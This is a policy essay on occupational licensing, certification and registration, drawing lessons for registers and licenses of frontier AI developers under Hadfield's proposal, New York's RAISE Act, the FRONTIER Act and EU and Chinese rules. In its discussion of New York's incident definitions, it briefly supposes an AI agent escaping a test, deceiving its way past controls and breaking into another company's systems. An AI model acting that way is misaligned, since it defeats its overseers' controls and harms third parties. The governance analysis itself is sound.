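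Results like these are unusual. Farronato and colleagues list studies of electricians, contractors, dentists, accountants, physicians and Uber drivers that found either no improvement or worse quality under stricter rules. The study of dentists found that US Air Force recruits from the strictest states had no better dental health than other recruits. Some evidence from the early twentieth century is more favorable. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2005 study that found fewer deaths from appendicitis in states with stricter medical licensing, though it used data from only three years, each a decade apart.

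### Licenses as a signal to employers

Licensing can also help workers whom employers would otherwise misjudge. An employer who can't see applicants' criminal records may assume that a Black man is more likely to have one. Some licensing laws exclude people with felony convictions, and a license issued under one of these laws corrects that assumption.

Blair and Chung (2025), in *Job Market Signaling Through Occupational Licensing*, tested this idea with newly collected data on these laws. A license raised Black men's wages most in occupations that restrict felons. The effect was especially strong at small businesses and in states with "ban-the-box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. This pattern fits the explanation, because the license raised wages most where employers probably had the fewest other ways to check an applicant's record.

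*A Model of Occupational Licensing and Statistical Discrimination* (Blair and Chung, 2020) shows theoretically that a license carries more information about workers who find it more costly to get. Employers learn nothing from a free license, since anyone can have it, and an infinitely costly one excludes everyone.

The benefit goes only to people who can get the license. Someone with a conviction is barred from the occupation, even if the offense has nothing to do with the work. A voluntary certificate with the same background check might provide the same signal without barring people who don't have one.

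### Who runs the licensing boards

Licensing laws usually leave much of the detail to state boards. The libertarian magazine Reason reports that more than 75% of US boards can make rules, which lets them interpret the law, write examinations and penalize practitioners. It also reports that about 85% of roughly 1,700 boards reserve most of their seats for active license holders in the occupation. The Cato Institute's *Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards* gives the same share and adds that statutes require these majorities. Both organizations oppose much of the present licensing system. Allensworth's *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), a study of the boards' work and membership, counts 1,790 boards.

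Professional associations also often influence who sits on a board. Slivinski (2022) found in *Choosing the Gatekeepers* that laws in dozens of states require the governor to choose board members from a list written by the industry's association. Boards need people who understand the work, but these people also gain when the board keeps competitors out.

Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work* describes research on cosmetology boards by Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor there. As African-style hair braiding became popular, the boards sought to bring it under their own rules, which limited the number of licensed braiders and made the service more expensive.

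The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). Six of the board's eight members were practicing dentists elected by other dentists. When non-dentists began whitening teeth at lower prices, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices and rarely about harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters telling the non-dentists and their suppliers to stop, and the non-dentists left the market.

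The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, treated this as an illegal attempt to exclude rivals. The board argued that antitrust law didn't apply to it because it was a state agency. The Court ruled against the board six to three, holding that a board controlled by active members of the profession is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not work in the same market, must review the substance of the board's decisions, and must be able to veto or change them.

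### What carries over to frontier AI

These studies cover markets with thousands of small sellers, and most of the harm they measure is fairly common and falls on the customer. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and the harms that most concern legislators are rare, very large and likely to fall on people who aren't customers.

The evidence that licensing reduces entry and raises prices is the most consistent, and the direction of the effect probably carries over to frontier AI, but the size doesn't. Kleiner and Soltas put the cost of a license at about 11% of a worker's lifetime income. For a developer that spends $1 billion on a model, an assessment costing $10 million would add only 1%, though a delay of several months might cost far more. But losing one seller matters more when there are only a few. If one of five developers drops out, customers lose a fifth of their options, and the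 remaining companies may find it easier to raise prices.

The evidence on quality applies less well to frontier AI. Few customers would pay extra for a chatbot because it refuses to help other people build biological weapons, so their spending is a poor measure of that safeguard's value, and their ratings would miss it too. The disappointing results for home repairs and dentistry are therefore only weak evidence against licensing frontier models for catastrophic risk, though they aren't evidence for it either.

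Midwifery is a closer match for frontier AI, because the harm was deadly and too rare for individual clients to judge. But regulators knew what caused much of it and had inexpensive remedies, which were washing hands and calling a doctor promptly. Frontier AI has few safeguards that are as well understood. Securing a model's weights against theft may be one, since the danger is clear and an inspector can check the precautions. The midwifery results give more support to a license that enforces a few such basic precautions than to one that requires a long, demanding examination. Most studies of stricter rules found no further gain in quality.

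An AI license would also be much harder to evaluate. Anderson and colleagues could compare dozens of states over 40 years, with deaths recorded every year. Suppose frontier AI carried a 1% annual risk of a catastrophe and licensing halved it. The average wait for a catastrophe would rise from 100 years to 200, so decades without one would be weak evidence that the license worked. Regulators would have to rely on more frequent events, such as thefts of weights or failures of safeguards, and nobody knows how well those predict a catastrophe.

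Practitioner control could also be a bigger problem than it is in dentistry. Much of the expertise needed to write AI safety standards is inside the companies that would need the license. A dental board member doesn't know most of the state's dentists, but a board member from an AI company would be voting on licenses for that company's few direct rivals.

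## What have certification and registration done in practice?

Friedman expected that certification could do the job of licensing. Comparing licensed work with unlicensed work, or strict licenses with loose ones, can't show whether he was right. Occupations that move between licensing and certification allow a more direct comparison, and Germany moved dozens of them at once.

### Germany's master craftsman's certificate

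Before 2004, a German opening a business in a trade such as tiling or tailoring generally needed a *Meisterbrief*, a master craftsman's certificate that requires advanced training and an examination. Employees didn't need one. In January 2004 the government dropped the requirement in 53 trades. Craftsmen in those trades could still take the examination and advertise the title, and their firms still had to join a crafts chamber. In Friedman's terms, the reform replaced a license with a voluntary certificate and a register. Other trades, including roofing and plumbing, still required a license, so researchers could use them for comparison. In 2020 the government restored the license in 12 of the 53 trades.

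ifh Göttingen's *Stellungnahme zur Wiedereinführung der Meisterpflicht im Handwerk* (2019), a statement to the German parliament's economics committee, is a useful review of the research. The institute favored bringing back the master craftsman's license, and it is close to the industry. Deutsches Handwerksinstitut's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2025) includes it among the research institutes under the crafts sector's umbrella organization. Its position and ties make it more credible when it admits that evidence on quality and prices is missing.

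Researchers agree that the reform led to many new businesses. It especially helped women, immigrants and people with few qualifications to start firms. The number of start-ups stayed high for years among tilers, parquet layers, interior decorators and photographers, but hardly changed in some other trades. Bredtmann, Otten and Rammert found a large, lasting increase in entry in *Entry Barriers and Business Dynamism* (2025), which used records covering the whole crafts sector. Closures also rose after a delay, but the number of firms still grew.

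Comparisons with the licensed trades may understate the effect, because the government also loosened many of their rules and entry rose there too. Experienced journeymen could now open a business in some of these trades, and an owner without the certificate could hire a manager who had one.

Firms founded after the reform seem to have been less durable. Of the firms founded in the deregulated trades in 2001, 69% lasted five years, compared with 46% of those founded in 2007. These figures, which ifh Göttingen took from the records of selected chambers, don't isolate the effect of the reform, because the later firms also went through the 2009 recession. Studies based on a large household survey disagree about whether the reform made closure more likely. If it did, customers lost some protection, because a closed firm can't honor its warranty and, in Shavell's terms, has no assets left for a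 victim to claim.

Training also declined. The number of people passing the master's examination fell by more than half in the deregulated trades but only slightly in the others. By 2017, 26% of owners who had started their firms after the reform held the certificate, compared with 74% of those who had started before it. Apprenticeships also fell, but only from 2009. Firms that train apprentices normally have to show that they can teach, through either the master's examination or a separate test. The government had suspended this requirement from 2003 to 2009, which probably hid the reform's effect on apprenticeships until then. *Does occupational deregulation affect in-company vocational training?* (Runst and Thomä, 2018) examines this link and is part of the evidence behind the institute's conclusion.

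The institute wanted the license back mainly because of this loss of training, and less because of any danger to customers. It argued that a less skilled workforce would weaken innovation across the economy.

Economists learned very little about how the reform affected prices, because Germany has no price index for individual crafts. Incomes provide indirect evidence. Most studies found that employees' wages fell slightly, but researchers found no change in the incomes of the self-employed, whom the license had protected most directly. Either competition was already strong before 2004, or the newcomers took few customers from established firms.

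Nobody has measured the effect on quality either. A survey of expert assessors found that tilers without formal qualifications caused more cases of damage, but the tilers' trade association commissioned the survey. ifh Göttingen also describes research by Rupieper and Proeger that found no new certificates or quality seals had caught on after the reform. Customers relied on local reputation, which may work poorly in a large city where firms come and go.

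*Masterful Meisters?* (Fredriksen, Runst and Bizer, 2016) provides the best evidence on whether customers can learn anything from the voluntary certificate. It studied about 5,100 firms on MyHammer, a website where customers hire craftsmen and rate them afterward. Firms with a master craftsman had a 93% chance of getting the top overall rating, compared with 91% for other firms. On the more detailed quality scale, the chances of a top mark were 83% and 80%, respectively. Certified firms also stayed on the site longer, by a median of about 256 days.

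These differences are small, and the study compares firms after the reform rather than the same trades before and after it. The sample is also imperfect because it includes painters, whose trade ifh Göttingen lists among those that kept a license. Fredriksen and colleagues couldn't determine whether customers used the certificate when choosing a firm.

Their data also can't show whether the training makes craftsmen better or whether better craftsmen are more likely to take it. The certificate is a good sign for customers either way, but the difference should matter to legislators. If the examination only sorts people, making it compulsory improves nobody's work and raises average quality only by shutting people out.

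In early results from 2020, Runst and Thomä (2024), in *Deregulierung, Re-Regulierung*, found that the effects of the 2004 reform had begun to reverse in the relicensed trades, though they said later work would have to show whether this result holds. *Frauen im Handwerk*, a KOFA report on the craft workforce, cites the same research as evidence that more people in those trades are passing the master's examination. The pandemic makes these results harder to interpret because the lockdowns and the new license requirement affected firms at the same time, as Haverkamp, Runst and Proeger (2021) explain in *Das Handwerk zwischen Corona-Krise und Rückvermeisterung*.

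Relicensing is also weakened by the overlap between many crafts, because a founder can sometimes avoid a license by registering in a neighboring trade with lighter rules. An interior decorator does some of the same work as a painter, and a floor layer some of the same work as a tiler. ifh Göttingen warned in 2019 that requiring a license for only one trade in such a pair could be useless. An AI license that covered one kind of model but not a close substitute would have the same problem.

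### When certified nurses needed a license

By 1950 every US state certified nurses, and some already required a license. The other states made licenses mandatory at different times over the following decades. The economists Law and Marks used these differences in timing to estimate the effect of banning unlicensed practice where certification already existed.

Licensing raised nurses' wages by an estimated 5% to 10%, with no evidence that it reduced the number of people working as nurses. Wages rose faster for minority nurses than for others, though the estimates don't rule out a small fall in the number of minority nurses.

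If the ban had raised wages only by keeping people out, the number of nurses should have fallen. Perhaps employers valued licensed nurses more, or the laws led uncertified nurses to qualify instead of leaving. Neither explanation shows that patients got better care, which the study didn't measure. The wage increase of 5% to 10% is smaller than the 15% that Kleiner and Soltas estimated for licensing in general, as one would expect if certification had already raised wages.

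Surveys of the whole workforce are a poor substitute for such studies. No large US government survey asked separately about licenses and certificates until a panel that ran from 2008 to 2013. Even with good data, comparing licensed and certified workers partly means comparing different jobs, since a licensed dentist would earn more than a certified mechanic under almost any rules. Such comparisons can be misleading. ifh Göttingen cites several studies of Germany in which workers in regulated occupations earned more than workers in unregulated ones, yet removing the license lowered wages only a little.

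### Restaurant hygiene grades

Governments can also inspect sellers and publish the results. Unlike a voluntary certificate, a published grade reaches customers even when the seller wants to hide it. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants in 1998. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and concluded in 2003 that the cards had cut hospitalizations for food-borne illness by 20%. Their result became a standard example of how information alone can protect the public.

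*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the evidence that Los Angeles's restaurant grades reduced foodborne illness didn't hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state in the years before grading began, and illness then fell sharply across Southern California in 1998. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to Southern California counties that hadn't changed their rules, they found the same apparent effect.

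The data also covered few years, and a handful of outbreaks caused most of the hospitalizations. Any county that had an outbreak just before a new policy would therefore seem to benefit from it. Better methods avoid this mistake, but they can't detect even fairly large effects in such data.

Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply. They wrote that hospitalizations in Los Angeles did fall relative to the rest of the state, but that the difference was clear only in comparison with central and northern California and could have been due to chance in comparison with the rest of Southern California. The neighboring counties are the better comparison because they went through the same outbreak. The 20% figure is therefore unreliable, although the new work doesn't show that the grades failed.

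Grades seem to influence customers when they are easy to see. San Francisco and the review site Yelp tested this by posting the city's hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, an account of the project, this reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to get another. But Farronato and colleagues found that customers ignored a badge showing that a tradesman had a license. Customers may learn more from a warning about a few bad sellers than from a mark of approval that most sellers have.

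Inspectors can also make restaurant grades unreliable. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure rules, describes some evidence that inspectors in Los Angeles became more lenient over time. It also cites work by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Once a grade affects a restaurant's income, an inspector who gives a low one can expect an argument, so average grades may rise even if kitchens do not improve.

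### Report cards for heart surgery

Sellers can also improve a published score by choosing easier customers. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied health care report cards, which publish how each doctor's or hospital's patients fared. New York and Pennsylvania had introduced them for heart surgery.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients a year. Ninety have a 1% risk of dying, and ten sicker patients have an 11% risk. On average two patients die, a death rate of 2%. If the surgeon turns away the ten sickest, the rate falls to 1% with no change in skill. A report card can adjust for how ill the patients were, but only as far as the records show it, and the surgeon may see signs of illness that the records leave out.

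Dranove and colleagues found evidence of this kind of selection in national data on patients in Medicare, the US public insurance program that mainly covers older people. They also found that the report cards led to better matches between patients and hospitals. Overall, though, treatment used more resources and patients did worse, especially the sicker ones. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

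The surgeons in this study already had licenses, so the result doesn't show what would happen if certificates replaced licenses. It is relevant to any certificate based on a measured result, because the people being scored will try to improve their scores, and the easiest way to do so may hurt the people the scores were supposed to help.

### Trust seals for websites

In theory, certification works because good sellers find the test worth taking and bad sellers can't pass it. Neither has to be true if the test is easy and sellers pay the certifier. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* examines TRUSTe, then the best-known seller of seals that websites could display to reassure visitors about privacy.

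Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reported that 5.4% of websites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one. He took the sites from a major internet provider's list of more than 500,000 top websites and used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that identified untrustworthy sites through automated visits. The gap remained when he looked only at more complex commercial sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

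A well-known shop gains little from a certification seal because customers already trust it, while an unknown site with something to hide may gain a lot. If both can pass the certifier's test, the dubious site will be keener to pay. A harder test could prevent this, but Edelman (2006) pointed out that a certifier paid for each certificate earns nothing by rejecting an applicant. Sites should eventually stop buying a worthless seal, but that may take years because most visitors see it on honest sites and have no reason to doubt it.

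Edelman's percentages imply that an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal. For a seal to be evidence that a site is trustworthy, the test must be strict enough to offset the difference in who applies. If untrustworthy sites are three times as likely to apply and every trustworthy applicant passes, the test must reject more than two-thirds of the untrustworthy applicants.

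TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, replying that 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that every certified site had first had to change its policies, practices or website. But Edelman's finding could hold even if TRUSTe's test were fairly effective. Suppose 100 sites apply and TRUSTe rejects 12, all of them untrustworthy. If 5.4% of the remaining 88, or about five sites, are also untrustworthy, the test has caught roughly 70% of the bad applicants, but the certified sites are still more likely to be untrustworthy than the average website.

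TRUSTe's better defense is that its standards covered the use of personal information, whereas SiteAdvisor judged sites more broadly. A site might follow its privacy policy and still be worth avoiding. But visitors probably didn't make that distinction, and a seal that people read as a general promise of safety can mislead them even if the certifier applies its narrow standard honestly.

Edelman contrasted TRUSTe with BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, and did not condemn all seals. The German master's certificate also seems to attract the better firms, probably because weak candidates find its long training and examination harder to complete. Whether a voluntary certificate draws the best or the worst applicants appears to depend largely on how hard it is to earn.

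### Registers of people

BrokerCheck, a public database of US financial advisers' disciplinary records, offers a partial test of Friedman's case for registration. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, runs the database, which includes advisers' disputes with customers.

Under Friedman's definitions, however, the advisers are licensed as well as listed on a public register. People who sell securities in the United States "register" with FINRA, but they must also pass qualifying examinations, and FINRA can bar them from the industry.

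Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, as did more than 15% at some of the largest firms. About a third of advisers with a record were repeat offenders. In the 2016 version of the paper, advisers with a past offense were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit a new one. A careful customer could therefore find useful information in the register.

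Many customers apparently don't check financial advisers' misconduct records. About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those find new ones in the industry within a year, so more than 70 of every 100 offenders may still be advising clients a year later. Egan and colleagues found misconduct concentrated in firms that serve ordinary retail customers, and in counties with older, richer and less educated populations. Some firms seem almost to specialize in misconduct and serve clients who don't check, while others use a clean reputation to attract better-informed clients. The trade publication PLANADVISER, in *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*, suggests that unsophisticated investors don't check because they don't know the records exist.

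Without the register, advisers might behave worse and employers might dismiss fewer of them. The data can't test this, because every adviser in the data was registered. The register has let outsiders measure how common misconduct is and which firms tolerate it, because FINRA records misconduct in one place.

The German reform doesn't show the effect of registration alone either, because the voluntary certificate remained available. None of these studies follows an occupation that gained only a register, or compares registered practitioners with unregistered ones, so the case for pure registration still depends mostly on theory. Occupations that gain only a register may be rare because legislators who create one tend to add examinations or conduct rules.

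### The evidence on each tier

In the table below, "strong" means several studies with a comparison group broadly agree. "Moderate" means the finding comes from one such study, or from several that partly disagree. "Weak" covers raw figures, disputed results and indirect measures.

The column on harm matters most for frontier AI, and it has the largest gaps. Diners, patients, website visitors and investors all bore the risks of their own choices, so even a successful label in these markets would be little evidence that labels protect third parties. This research has not tested the prediction that certification does little for third parties, or the hope that a register would make companies more careful about harming them.

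| Tier | Quality | Entry | Price | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | No direct evidence | Little effect expected, since the authority can't refuse anyone; no direct evidence | Little effect expected; no direct evidence | Records identify riskier financial advisers, but many offenders keep working. Weak, because advisers also need a license in substance |
| Certification | Customers rate certified German craft firms slightly higher (weak); sites with a lenient, paid seal were less trustworthy (moderate) | Many more firms opened when Germany made its certificate voluntary (strong) | Nurses earned less under certification than under licensing (moderate); no usable data on German craft prices | Benefit of hygiene grades disputed (weak); sicker heart patients did worse after report cards (moderate) |
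| Licensing | Stricter rules seldom improve measured quality (moderate) | Fewer practitioners in most occupations, though not among nurses or midwives (strong) | Higher wages and prices (strong) | Fewer mothers died after states first licensed midwives (moderate); little evidence on harm to outsiders |

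## What would a register of frontier developers and models achieve?

The research on occupations does not test a register on its own, so the case for one in AI depends heavily on its design. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, has done much of that design work. Her register would give governments information they now get only if companies volunteer it. It would also let officials take a model off the market, which is closer to licensing.

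### Hadfield's proposal

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* why this is unusual. A regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart, and use published science to predict how it will behave. Frontier models are harder to study because developers keep their methods secret, few outsiders could afford to build a comparable model, and no science predicts what a larger one will be able to do.

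Under Hadfield's plan, the government sets a threshold near the abilities of the best existing models. In 2023 that meant slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. The threshold marks the limit of the government's knowledge, which may not be where the danger begins. Hadfield expects the threshold to move.

Any developer that wants to deploy a model above the threshold must register it. The developer reports how much computation and data it used, where the data came from, how many parameters the model has, which tests it ran, and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks. It keeps the model and the training data. Officials keep the filing confidential, much as they do tax returns, and can penalize a developer that lies or leaves things out. But the developer doesn't have to meet a standard or run any particular test, so one that had done no safety testing could say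 so and still register.

Commercial buyers would have to check that a model is on the register and would face penalties if they didn't. Hadfield compares them to employers, who must check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. Requiring buyers to check would spread enforcement across many companies. It would also reach foreign developers, who would have to register to sell to any law-abiding business.

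Finally, officials can suspend a registration. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch" and gives the example of a developer that reports a dangerous ability its rivals haven't yet tested for. Because buyers have to check the register, a suspension could quickly halt a model's use.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a report that Hadfield co-wrote, fills in many details. Developers would register before deployment and confirm or update each entry twice a year. To reduce paperwork, they could group related models into families and keep full entries only for the most capable ones. The report rules out licensing requirements and mandatory standards.

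### When a register becomes a license

The duty on buyers mainly makes staying off the register more expensive, because an unregistered developer would lose its business customers. It doesn't by itself turn the register into a license, since any developer can still join by filing.

The grounds for suspending a model matter more. In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues proposed removing models from the register for inadequate or deceptive filings, which a developer could correct. In 2026 Hadfield gave the example of suspending a model because officials had discovered a risk, and that is a licensing decision.

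Hadfield's plan still differs from licensing because a registered model can stay on the market until officials object, whereas a model that needs a license must wait for their approval. An understaffed office would therefore delay every release under licensing but might never stop one under Hadfield's plan.

The off-switch would work best for models that developers run on their own computers. Hadfield suggests that a buyer's software could check the registration each time it sends the model a request. But a company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running its copy, and criminals wouldn't check. Hadfield also leaves open whether purely internal use should require a check.

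Suspension could also discourage the disclosures that the register is meant to collect. If reporting a dangerous ability could take a developer's model off the market, the developer has a reason not to look for it, and nothing in the plan requires it to look. A register without a power to suspend avoids this problem, but officials then need another law to act on what they learn.

### Four registers compared

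New York's register is the closest to operating in the United States. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The section that creates the register, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The registration clause of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has almost the same wording.

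Both statements cover the company's names, offices, major owners and contacts but not its models, so these registers are much narrower than Hadfield's. They would also do little for victims, because anyone can already find the address of a leading AI company, and a list of companies doesn't help identify which model an attacker used.

Other duties in the same laws would provide more useful information. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

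But New York defines those incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone, its developer would generally have to report this only if the model had used deception to get around its controls. The FRONTIER Act has no injury requirement for thefts or losses of control, which makes it better at collecting early warnings.

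The European Union's AI Act registers models instead of companies. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets, or will meet, the law's test for "systemic risk". The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can reject that argument, but it can't prevent a launch by refusing the notice. Since August 2026, it has been able to use other powers to restrict a model.

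| Register | Who files | What they file | Who can read it | Can officials refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Company details, renewed at least every two years; separate risk summaries and incident reports | The public can see the list of developers; officials keep risk summaries and incident reports confidential but may share them with other agencies | No |
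| FRONTIER Act, section 4 (proposed) | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations that also pass revenue and spending tests | Company details, renewed at least every year; separate risk summaries and incident reports | The public can see the list of developers; federal officials and participating state attorneys general can read the confidential reports | No |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evidence that the model meets the test | The Commission reads the notice and publishes a list of models | No, but the Commission can restrict a model under other powers |
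| China's generative AI filing | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | A security assessment and details of the service | Internet regulators read the filing and publish a list of services | Yes |

### China's filing system

Hadfield uses both "registration" and "licensing" for China's rules. A footnote mentions "registration regimes for algorithms and chatbots", while the main text describes a security standard "governing the licensing of AI models". Both descriptions are reasonable because China has two kinds of filing.

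China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms set up a form of registration. Certain providers must file details within ten working days after starting a service, and regulators must accept a complete filing.

The 2023 rules on generative AI added a security assessment for services offered to the public that could influence opinion. In practice, regulators review these services before public release and can withhold approval. Baidu, for example, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to everyone in August 2023 only after receiving approval. Hadfield notes that a 2024 draft standard requires a model to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard question bank "correctly".

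China's generative AI filing works as permission, so it belongs with licensing. It applies only to public release, because the 2023 rules exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. Much of the review concerns politically sensitive content, but the review is still a condition of a license, like the Texas pharmacists' oath.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, observe that many other registration systems also require government approval.

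### The threshold problem

A register gives officials no information about models below its threshold. New York and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less, and that some of those had advanced the frontier. He added that most of the recent growth in capabilities had come from better algorithms.

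Anthropic might still have to register, because a company becomes a frontier developer once it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the threshold. But the duty to publish a report before release applies model by model. Anthropic could therefore be on the register and still release one of the world's most capable models without a report, while a weaker model trained with more computation would need one.

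This gap will probably grow. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to review the threshold every two years, but only to decide whether to raise it.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that legislators still favor compute thresholds because computation is easy to measure, hard to manipulate, and possible to estimate before training begins. But compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are only a proxy for risk. Guha and colleagues add that a model can gain abilities after release, when users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to other software.

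Companies may also design products to stay just under a threshold. Guha and colleagues describe how the chipmaker Nvidia responded to US export controls by making slower chips that it could still sell to China. An AI developer could similarly stop training just short of 10²⁶ operations. This would be harmless if it made the model less dangerous, but the developer might achieve the same abilities by other means.

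The EU's threshold is more flexible. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", but the Commission can also designate models below that figure and change the figure as technology improves. In California, an early version of SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models below its compute threshold if they were likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This would have kept efficient models within the law, but regulators would have had to decide which benchmarks to use, and a developer might not have known in advance whether its model would qualify.

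The final version of SB 1047 replaced that test with a minimum training cost of $100 million. A model had to pass both the computation and cost tests, so the change could only narrow the law's coverage. New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, also used a cost test. It covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on computation, as Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes. The final law uses annual revenue instead.

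### Using company spending instead

The cost of training a single model is a poor replacement for computation, because better algorithms reduce both. A company's total spending on AI development is more promising, because a company that finds a cheaper way to train models will often spend the savings on more research, so its total may not fall. The FRONTIER Act's measure of spending includes research, training, security and evaluation, and it counts spending by affiliates. But the bill uses spending only to narrow the group of companies that have already passed the computation test. If spending were an alternative to that test, it could bring in a leading developer whose models all used less than 10²⁶ operations.

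A spending test would sometimes cover the wrong companies, such as a carmaker that spends $1 billion on driverless cars without training a general-purpose model. Legislators could avoid this by covering only companies that train foundation models, the broad, adaptable models that the FRONTIER Act already defines. A company that cheaply reproduces a rival's work, for example by training its model on the rival's outputs, is harder to deal with. Its model might be nearly as dangerous, but its spending could be far below the threshold. Officials would need a power like the Commission's to designate such models individually.

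Spending also identifies only the developer, so the register would still need a rule for which of the developer's models to list. One option is to list the most capable model in each family, as McKernon and colleagues suggest.

Covering too many companies does less harm with a register than with a license. A company that registers unnecessarily loses a fee and some staff time, whereas an unnecessary license could delay a useful product for months. A register can therefore have a lower threshold, as long as officials can still read the filings. Guha and colleagues noted that Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, already hosted more than 120,000 of them in 2023. They also warned that burdening academic and open-source researchers could reduce what governments learn, since much public knowledge of large models comes from their work. A high spending threshold, combined with the power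 to designate models, would exempt nearly all of these researchers.

### Unread, false and late filings

New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, about three months before the law takes effect. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that the new deputy director, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company. The office probably won't receive many filings, since ten companies, if that many registered, would send about 40 quarterly summaries a year. It is harder to find people who can tell whether a summary is right.

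New York's law requires the office to review developers' incident reports but not the quarterly summaries. The FRONTIER Act would require federal officials to review both.

The state has since added enforcement and testing capacity. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A state research center will also test models itself instead of relying on companies' claims (Shanklin, *New York will independently test AI models*, 2026). *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sharing the confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. This could let more experts read the reports, but it could also raise the risk of leaks.

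Regulators can't verify every filing just by reading it. Checking a claim about training data or test results may require an in-depth audit, and Guha and colleagues doubt that regulators would have the staff or the authority for one. They cite the US register of clinical trials as a warning. In one sample, almost 55% of trials had broken federal reporting rules, although sponsors risked penalties of thousands of dollars a day, which officials had avoided imposing.

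New York's penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day. A year of fines would cost a company with $500 million in revenue about 0.07% of that revenue. The FRONTIER Act would set the penalty at $10,000 a day. McKernon and colleagues would instead fine developers a percentage of their turnover. A 1% fine would cost the same company $5 million, equal to more than 13 years of New York's daily penalty. New York's attorney general can seek larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation, when a large developer fails to submit a required document.

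Registration can make companies more honest. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register, and suggest that AI developers might similarly improve their internal checks. Regulators could strengthen this effect by making developers register their tests in advance, including the data and measures they plan to use, so that they couldn't report only the flattering results.

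### A listing mistaken for approval

New York will publish the names of the developers that register, and some customers may mistake a listing for a sign of safety. Hadfield's plan would make this mistake more likely because it requires companies to check the register before buying, and they may think that they have checked the model. Hadfield and colleagues encouraged a version of this idea in 2023, when they wrote that registration would separate scrupulous developers from those who deserve closer scrutiny. But a reckless company may also be willing to register.

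Medical device makers must register with the US Food and Drug Administration, whose rules treat it as misleading to suggest that registration means official approval. Neither New York's registration section nor the FRONTIER Act's has a rule like this, though one would be easy to add.

### Does registration lead to licensing?

Friedman warned that registration tends to be the first step toward certification and licensing, and some supporters of an AI register hope it will be. Hadfield and colleagues called registration "an important foundational step" wherever policymakers see a need for licensing. Hadfield's later version gives officials broader grounds for suspending a model.

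China fits Friedman's warning best. In 2022 it required filings after launch, and in 2023 it began requiring reviews before launch. But the Chinese government already licensed many kinds of online publishing, so it might have required approval for chatbots even without the earlier register.

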